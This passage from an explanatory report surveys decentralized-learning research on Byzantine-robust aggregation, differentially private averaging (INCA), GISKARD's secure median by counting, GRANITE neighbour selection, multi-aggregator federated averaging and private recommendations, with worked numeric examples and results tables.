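They tested it on 26 honest participants in two fully connected groups of 13, with each participant linked to eight in the other group. This gives μ₂ = 16, so the theoretical limit is b = 8. The guarantee for clipping covers up to three Byzantine neighbours, and the one for discarding covers one. The researchers varied the number of Byzantine neighbours from 1 to 11 while the participants learned to classify digits from MNIST. The new attack damaged three older rules more than Dissensus or another established attack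 did, while CS₊ was highly resilient. The rules broke down in the order the theory predicts.

Each learning experiment used only one random seed, so small differences between rules may be due to chance. The simpler tests, in which participants only averaged numbers, used six. The attackers in all these tests were unusually well informed, since they saw every honest participant's model and tuned their messages to each victim.

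### Private averaging with noise that cancels

Curious participants require a different kind of guarantee. Suppose 10,000 people want to know the average of their private values. Under local differential privacy, each person adds noise of standard deviation s to their own value, which leaves noise of standard deviation s/100 in the average. If a trusted party instead added the noise once, to the sum, only s/10,000 would remain. For values between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula gives an s of about 48. The error is typically about 0.48 without the trusted party, which makes the average useless, and 0.0048 with it.

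Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025), in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*, almost close this gap without a trusted party or a server. In their protocol, INCA, each participant first adds a small amount of permanent noise to its value. It then releases the result in instalments, each hidden by large temporary noise that it removes in the next round. If the value is 0.6 after the permanent noise, and the participant draws temporary noise of 5 and −3, it releases

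- 0.2 + 5 = 5.2
- 0.2 − 5 + (−3) = −7.8
- 0.2 − (−3) = 3.2

The three instalments add up to 0.6. Between instalments, participants send their running totals to neighbours, who mix them with their own. The mixing weights preserve the overall sum, so the only noise left at the end is the permanent noise. Each participant can cancel their own temporary noise without anyone else's help, which isn't possible with the pairwise masks described earlier.

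The privacy theorem assumes that everyone follows the protocol, although some participants may pool what they see. These attackers also know who sent messages to whom and see everyone's final totals. Each message gives them a linear equation, as in the reconstruction attack by El Mrini and colleagues, but the temporary noise adds more unknowns than they have equations. A change in the noise can therefore offset a change in one person's value, leaving the messages exactly the same. Sabater and colleagues calculated how much noise makes the two explanations for those messages almost equally likely.

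If nobody drops out and enough messages between honest participants remain hidden, the mean squared error can come arbitrarily close to

2 ln(1.25/δ) / (n_H n ε²)

where n_H of the n participants are honest. For a trusted party, n replaces n_H. For local differential privacy, the error is n times the trusted party's. With 1,024 participants, values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formulas give:

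| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted party | 0.0022 | 0.05 |
| INCA, nobody colluding | 0.0022 | 0.05 |
| INCA, half colluding | 0.0045 | 0.07 |
| INCA, 70% colluding | 0.0075 | 0.09 |
| Local differential privacy | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The theorem's condition holds if, over all rounds combined, messages the attackers don't see could carry information from any honest participant to any other. In simulations with 5,000 participants, half of them colluding, the condition held in all 100,000 runs when participants chose a new neighbour each round, with slightly more than 15 messages per participant. If participants keep the same neighbours and the attackers see every message of two honest participants, the condition fails. This failure doesn't prove that their data leak, but it is a reason to keep changing neighbours even when only some of the participants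 are attackers. Real participants can't check the condition because they don't know who is colluding.

### When participants drop out

Cancellation works only if participants stay until the end. If the participant in the example leaves for good after its first message, the noise of 5 stays in the total. Methods based on pairwise masks have the same problem, because nothing cancels the masks that the remaining partners shared with the departed participant.

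INCA limits the damage from dropouts in several ways. Each participant releases only a fraction of its value at a time, so each message needs less temporary noise to hide it, and less noise is left over if the participant disappears. A participant who loses the connection temporarily can rejoin and cancel the outstanding noise in the last round. If a neighbour is offline, the sender keeps the share it meant to send. Participants also track how much of everyone's values has entered the total, and divide by that amount instead of by n.

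Sabater and colleagues proved that privacy can hold despite permanent dropouts under conditions similar to those above, but measured accuracy only in simulations. The simulations had 200 participants, of whom 10% colluded and 5%, 10% or 20% left permanently at random times. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the mean squared error without dropouts would be about 0.015 for a trusted party and 2.9 for local differential privacy. INCA had a lower error than two existing methods, GOPA and CorDP-DME, at every dropout rate. GOPA came close only when a single participant left during its second round, in which participants correct for earlier dropouts. CorDP-DME had the highest error, although its participants sent about 200 messages each, compared with 20 for the other methods. Spreading INCA over 20 rounds instead of 10 reduced its error.

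These results apply to a single average. Training a model takes many averages, and each one uses up some of the privacy budget. The proofs also don't cover Byzantine participants, who could refuse to cancel their noise.

### Attackers who know only part of the data

Differential privacy normally protects a person even from an attacker who knows everybody else's data, but many protocols for secure multiparty computation are secure only while most participants are honest. In *Honest Fraction Differential Privacy*, Taibi and Ramon (2024) argue that a system combining the two adds more noise than it needs, because the noise protects against an attacker who controls nearly all participants, and such an attacker could break the cryptography anyway. They propose a definition similar to differential privacy in which the attacker can collude only with the owners of part of the data, and apply it to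 linear regression on large datasets.

Suppose a system adds up 10,000 values, of which the attacker knows half, and the other 5,000 are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. The sum of the unknown values then has a standard deviation of about 20, while any one person can change it by at most 1. Other people's data already hide that person to some extent, so the system may need less added noise. But if the attacker gets the honest participants' records from another source, such as a leaked database, this protection weakens, whereas the standard guarantee would still hold.

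## Protocols tested in simulation and as prototypes

Gaucher and colleagues' robust gossip requires participants to see their neighbours' models, while INCA keeps values private only if everyone follows the protocol. A system with both Byzantine and curious participants needs both robustness and privacy. Combining them is difficult because robust aggregation compares the individual updates that privacy protections hide.

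### Why privacy and robustness conflict

The simplest way to combine privacy with robustness is for all participants to add noise to their own updates and then apply a robust rule to the noisy messages. Suppose the honest updates all lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and local differential privacy requires noise with a standard deviation of 5. Three honest participants might then send 6.2, −3.9 and 2.4. An attacker's message of −5 would have stood out among the original updates, but is hard to distinguish from the noisy ones.

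A common definition of robustness shows what the noise costs. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, whichever n − f of the n participants are honest,

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest participants)

where x̄ is the average of the honest messages. The error that the definition allows therefore grows with the variance of those messages. In the example, noise raises the variance from at most 0.01 to about 25, so the allowed squared error grows at least 2,500-fold. Every coordinate of a model adds its own noise to the total.

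*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) cites impossibility results from Allouah and colleagues (2023), which show that meaningful local differential privacy sharply reduces the accuracy of robust learning. The alternative is to run the robust rule under secure multiparty computation and add noise only to its result. But the usual rules sort or compare updates, which is slow under encryption. Earlier decentralized designs also required either all participants to exchange messages with one another or one committee to process all the inputs.

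### Finding a median by counting

GISKARD, which REDEEM funded, finds the median of each coordinate without sorting. Participants compare their own values with a public number, which needs no cryptography, and the system only has to count the answers.

Suppose 10,000 participants each hold one value in the range (−1, 1], and they want the median to a precision of 1/1024. They first count the values at or below 0. If the count reaches 5,001, the median is in the lower half of the range, and otherwise they continue with the upper half. The first four counts might go like this:

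| Compared with | Values at or below it | Count after noise | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,800 | 3,804 | (0, 1] |
| 0.5 | 5,780 | 5,777 | (0, 0.5] |
| 0.25 | 4,790 | 4,791 | (0.25, 0.5] |
| 0.375 | 5,300 | 5,295 | (0.25, 0.375] |

After 11 counts the range is 2/2¹¹ = 1/1024 wide, and GISKARD returns its midpoint.

Counting also suits differential privacy, because one person can change a count by at most 1. GISKARD splits a single privacy budget, ρ, equally among the N counts, so each count needs noise with variance N/(2ρ). For ρ = 0.5 and 11 counts, the variance is 11 and the standard deviation is about 3.3. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this budget corresponds to an ε of about 5.3. In the example, about 4,000 participants fall within each unit of value near the median, so an error of 3.3 in the count moves the result by about 0.0008, less than the precision of 1/1024.

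That calculation uses the whole privacy budget on one coordinate in one round. Training for T rounds with d coordinates takes T × d × N counts, and the variance grows in proportion. For 100 rounds and 10,000 coordinates, the standard deviation is a thousand times larger, about 3,300. In a network of 10,000 participants, that is a third of the total and would obscure many of the counts. In a network of a million, it is 0.3%. GISKARD can therefore provide the same privacy with much less relative error in very large networks. The noise also weakens the formal robustness guarantee, because Touat and colleagues subtract the largest likely counting error from the number of Byzantine inputs that the method can tolerate.

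Each Byzantine participant can also shift a count by at most 1. The system checks every contribution b by computing b(1 − b) in secret, which gives zero only if b is 0 or 1. If a participant submits 50, the check gives −2,450, and the system replaces the contribution with 0. If 2,400 of the 10,000 participants are Byzantine and no privacy noise is added, the result differs from the honest average by at most about 1.7 standard deviations plus half the precision.

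### A tree of committees

No single group could check a million contributions quickly, so GISKARD arranges small committees in a tree. One count works as follows:

1. Each participant splits its 0 or 1 into secret shares and sends one to each member of its local committee. A few shares reveal nothing, but enough of them together reconstruct the value.
2. The committee checks the contributions, and each member adds up its shares. The members now hold shares of a local count that none of them knows.
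3. The committee passes this count, still in shares, to the committee above it, which adds the counts from its branches.
4. The top committee jointly adds noise, reveals the noisy total and sends the next comparison value down the tree.

Before training, participants agree on a random seed that determines who sits on which committee. In the calculations of resource use, committees are large enough that the chance that any of them is at least a quarter Byzantine is below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

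The security proof requires that fewer than a quarter of all participants are Byzantine and that the attacker chooses them before seeing the committees, because an attacker who could choose afterwards would target the top committee. The network must also be synchronous, meaning that every honest message arrives within a known time, which is a strong requirement for a million home computers or phones.

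### GISKARD's accuracy and cost

Touat and colleagues measured accuracy by running the median search without its cryptography. In the first tests, 25 of 100 participants were Byzantine and knew every honest update, which the full protocol would have hidden. The table gives the best test accuracy under Fall of Empires, an attack that pushes the model in the direction opposite to the average honest update. The trimmed mean discards extreme values in each coordinate, and CAF, a more elaborate filter, analyses how the updates vary together.

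| Dataset | Differences between participants' data | GISKARD's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Moderate | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| MNIST | Severe | 18% | 47% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Moderate | 71% | 71% | 78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Severe | 15% | 33% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Moderate | 21% | 26% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Severe | 11% | 11% | 29% |

In the severe MNIST setting, 49% of participants had at least three quarters of their images from one class. GISKARD's median matched or beat the trimmed mean under A Little Is Enough, a stealthier attack that stays within the normal spread of honest updates. On CIFAR-10, the median did reasonably well only when participants had nearly identical data, reaching 57% accuracy under Fall of Empires. CAF was the most robust throughout, but it requires too much computation to run securely.

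The comparison changes when the other methods must also provide privacy. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, the researchers simulated 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine. They compared GISKARD with local differential privacy followed by either the median or CAF, under four attacks and at three privacy levels. GISKARD was the most accurate in 11 of the 12 cases. Under the Fall of Empires attack at ε = 100, its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 16% for local differential privacy with CAF and 10% with the median. When attackers reversed the sign of their updates, GISKARD stayed near 91% at every privacy level and led both alternatives by about 56 percentage points at ε = 10.

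Touat and colleagues wrote the cryptographic components in Rust, derived formulas for how much data each one sends, and used the formulas to estimate traffic in networks of up to a million participants. If 1% of a million participants are Byzantine, the busiest participant handles an estimated 722 times less data than in a design with a single committee. The saving falls to about 310-fold at 5% and 14-fold at 20%. Total network traffic is somewhat higher than with a single committee.

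With 10% Byzantine participants, the busiest participant would still send and receive 1.99 terabytes to find the median of one coordinate with 10 counts. At one gigabit per second, the transfer alone would take more than four hours, and the data volume grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. Generating noise in the top committee accounts for 89.5% of the busiest participant's traffic, so participants outside that committee would handle much less. Even so, training a neural network this way is far from practical at these settings.

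### Changing neighbours without meeting mostly attackers

Reshuffling the communication graph spreads information faster and can reduce leakage, but participants need to find new neighbours, usually by exchanging lists of identifiers with their current ones. Byzantine participants can fill these lists with one another's identifiers until most of an honest participant's neighbours are Byzantine. Robust aggregation then fails because most of the models that participant receives are malicious.

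*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) proposes that participants remember every identifier they have ever received. A participant chooses neighbours by ranking its whole history with a hash function, which it regularly replaces. Repeating an identifier doesn't improve its rank, so flooding stops working once all the attackers' identifiers are in the history. As more honest identifiers arrive, the Byzantine share of the history falls towards the Byzantine share of the network.

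Belal and colleagues bound this share by assuming that every history contains all B Byzantine identifiers from the start:

B(t) = B / (B + C(t)), where C(t) = H − (H − C(0)) · e^(−αt/H)

H is the number of honest participants, C(t) is how many of them a participant knows about after t rounds, and α is the rate at which honest identifiers arrive. If 90 of 300 participants are Byzantine, and everyone starts with 60 identifiers (42 of them honest) and chooses 20 neighbours, the bound is 68% at the start, 43% after 20 rounds and 31% after 100. In simulations the share fell faster, nearing its final level within about 20 rounds.

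GRANITE uses this bound to decide how many neighbours' models to treat as suspicious. If the bound is 10%, a participant with 20 neighbours would have two Byzantine ones on average, but it treats 12 models as suspicious to keep the risk of missing any below one in a thousand. At 30% the same formula gives just over 19, which is the maximum GRANITE allows, so the adaptive threshold can adapt little when there are many attackers. It also showed no measurable benefit over a well-chosen fixed threshold when 10% of participants were Byzantine, although a fixed threshold that was too low prevented learning.

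The simulations compared GRANITE with BASALT, an existing method for choosing neighbours despite Byzantine participants. The 300 simulated participants had 20 neighbours each and trained on MNIST and Purchase100. The attackers combined flooding with Fall of Empires or A Little Is Enough. On MNIST, with 10% Byzantine participants using Fall of Empires, GRANITE reached an F1-score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 93%, and the most cautious version of BASALT reached 91%. When 30% were Byzantine, BASALT's models collapsed. After 40 rounds, 60% of its honest participants were no longer reachable by all the others, so even a perfect aggregation rule could not have spread what they learned.

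GRANITE kept learning with 30% Byzantine participants, but how well it did depended on the aggregation rule. On Purchase100 under the Fall of Empires attack, discarding the most distant models worked well and clipping them did not, although clipping has the better theoretical guarantee. Belal and colleagues suggest that clipping needs more neighbours. They also report that GRANITE works on graphs up to nine times sparser than theory requires, because the theory would demand more than 180 neighbours in the worst case. The theoretical guarantee covers every possible attack, however, whereas the experiments showed success against two. Belal and colleagues leave a convergence proof for GRANITE to future work.

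### Attackers with many identities

GRANITE assumes that attackers cannot create new identities, because a long memory helps only if the number of Byzantine identifiers is limited. If the 90 attackers in the example could create 10,000 more identifiers, 98% of the identifiers in a complete history would be Byzantine.

In a Sybil attack, an attacker creates false participants to gain influence. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes how attackers use the extra identities to amplify poisoning. Controlling who may join would help, but it often makes joining cumbersome or requires an invitation. In *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (2025), a conference paper on REDEEM's publication list, Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie address these attacks in networks that anyone can join.

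### Replacing one server with several

A less radical way to avoid relying on one server is to use several and tolerate some bad ones. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) does this for federated learning. Co-author Mathieu Gestin presented the work at REDEEM's Annecy retreat in 2025. The protocol tolerates Byzantine aggregators if they make up fewer than a third of the total and, unlike GISKARD, needs no limit on message delays. It requires the participants who supply updates to be honest, so it does not defend against poisoned updates.

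In each round, a public random procedure assigns participants to aggregators. A participant sends its assigned aggregator the message

h = g + A·s + e

where g is its update, e is a little noise, A is a public matrix and s is a short secret. The product A·s hides the update. The participant also splits s into shares, one for each aggregator. The aggregators combine their shares to reveal only the sum of a group's secrets, multiply that sum by A, and subtract the result from the sum of the messages. This leaves the group's total update plus noise. Sharing s is much cheaper than sharing the full mask. In the tests it had 410 to 710 numbers, against 25,000 in a typical update.

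A Byzantine aggregator might try to learn one person's contribution by revealing the sums of two groups that differ only by that person, then subtracting one sum from the other. Suppose one of four aggregators is Byzantine. Revealing a sum takes three aggregators, so the attacker needs two honest ones for each group. Each honest aggregator helps reveal only one sum per assigned group in each round, so after the first sum only one honest aggregator can still help, which is too few to reveal the second.

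The protocol also keeps fast participants from dominating the model. Each aggregator waits for more updates than it needs, then uses those from the participants it has included least often. To test this rule, Del Pozzo and colleagues simulated 1,500 participants with a single honest aggregator and no differential privacy. When fast and slow participants held different classes of images, the rule raised accuracy from about 50% to 98% on MNIST and from about 45% to 72% on CIFAR-5m, a large image dataset. When slow participants held 90% of the data, the rule cut the number of rounds needed to reach 95% accuracy on MNIST from 158 to 24. It gave no benefit when slow participants held 10% of the data.

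Including each person in fewer rounds also reduces the noise needed for the same privacy budget. With tight budgets, the protocol was more accurate than FLDP, an existing private method with one server. Tolerating more Byzantine aggregators lowered accuracy, because it required more noise.

### Private recommendations

Some useful calculations need only sums, which makes them easier to protect than a median. Nicolas, Sabater and colleagues apply this to recommender systems in PriviRec, which they presented at the CIKM 2025 conference and describe in *Secure Federated Graph-Filtering for Recommender Systems* (2025). PriviRec computes a matrix of how strongly items are related and a filter that keeps only the main patterns of taste.

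Suppose there are two films. Anna likes both, Bilal likes only the first and Chloé likes only the second. As vectors, their tastes are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying each person's vector by itself gives a small table of the pairs that person likes, and adding the three tables gives the item matrix:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Film 2 | 1 | 2 |

Two people like each film and one likes both. Secure aggregation can compute this sum without revealing anyone's table.

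The main patterns of taste are the matrix's leading eigenvectors. The power method finds the strongest one by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix, which can be done without the matrix itself. Starting from (1, 0), each person calculates how well the vector matches their tastes and multiplies their own taste vector by the result. Anna contributes (1, 1), Bilal (1, 0) and Chloé (0, 0), which add up to (2, 1). The next round gives (5, 4) and the one after that (14, 13). The two numbers become nearly equal, so the main pattern is that people who like one film tend to like the other.

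Every round releases another sum, which can itself leak information. The same five researchers therefore developed a version of the method with formal privacy guarantees, described in *Differentially Private and Decentralized Randomized Power Method* (2024).

A second version, PriviRec-k, reduces communication by approximating the item matrix with a limited number of patterns, but this lowers the quality of recommendations somewhat. For 10,000 items, the full matrix has 100 million entries, while 100 patterns take a million numbers. Nicolas and colleagues plan to adapt both versions to larger datasets.

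### Released software

The GISKARD and GRANITE papers link to public code in anonymized repositories, which researchers typically use for peer review. GISKARD's repository contains the Rust prototype, scripts for the figures and the accuracy experiments, which use a modified version of ByzFL, a Python framework for testing robust learning. GRANITE adds changing graphs and attackers to Gossipy, a Python library for simulating gossip learning. Others can use the code to check the experiments, but it is not packaged for a hospital or company to install and use.

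DecLearn, a Python package, is closer to that description, but it may not be a REDEEM product. Marc Tommasi, a co-author of Le Bars and colleagues' paper on generalization, presented it at the Rennes workshop in February 2026. The programme published by Gouy-Pailler and Ben Mokhtar does not include how old the package is or which of the workshop's three projects, if any, produced it.
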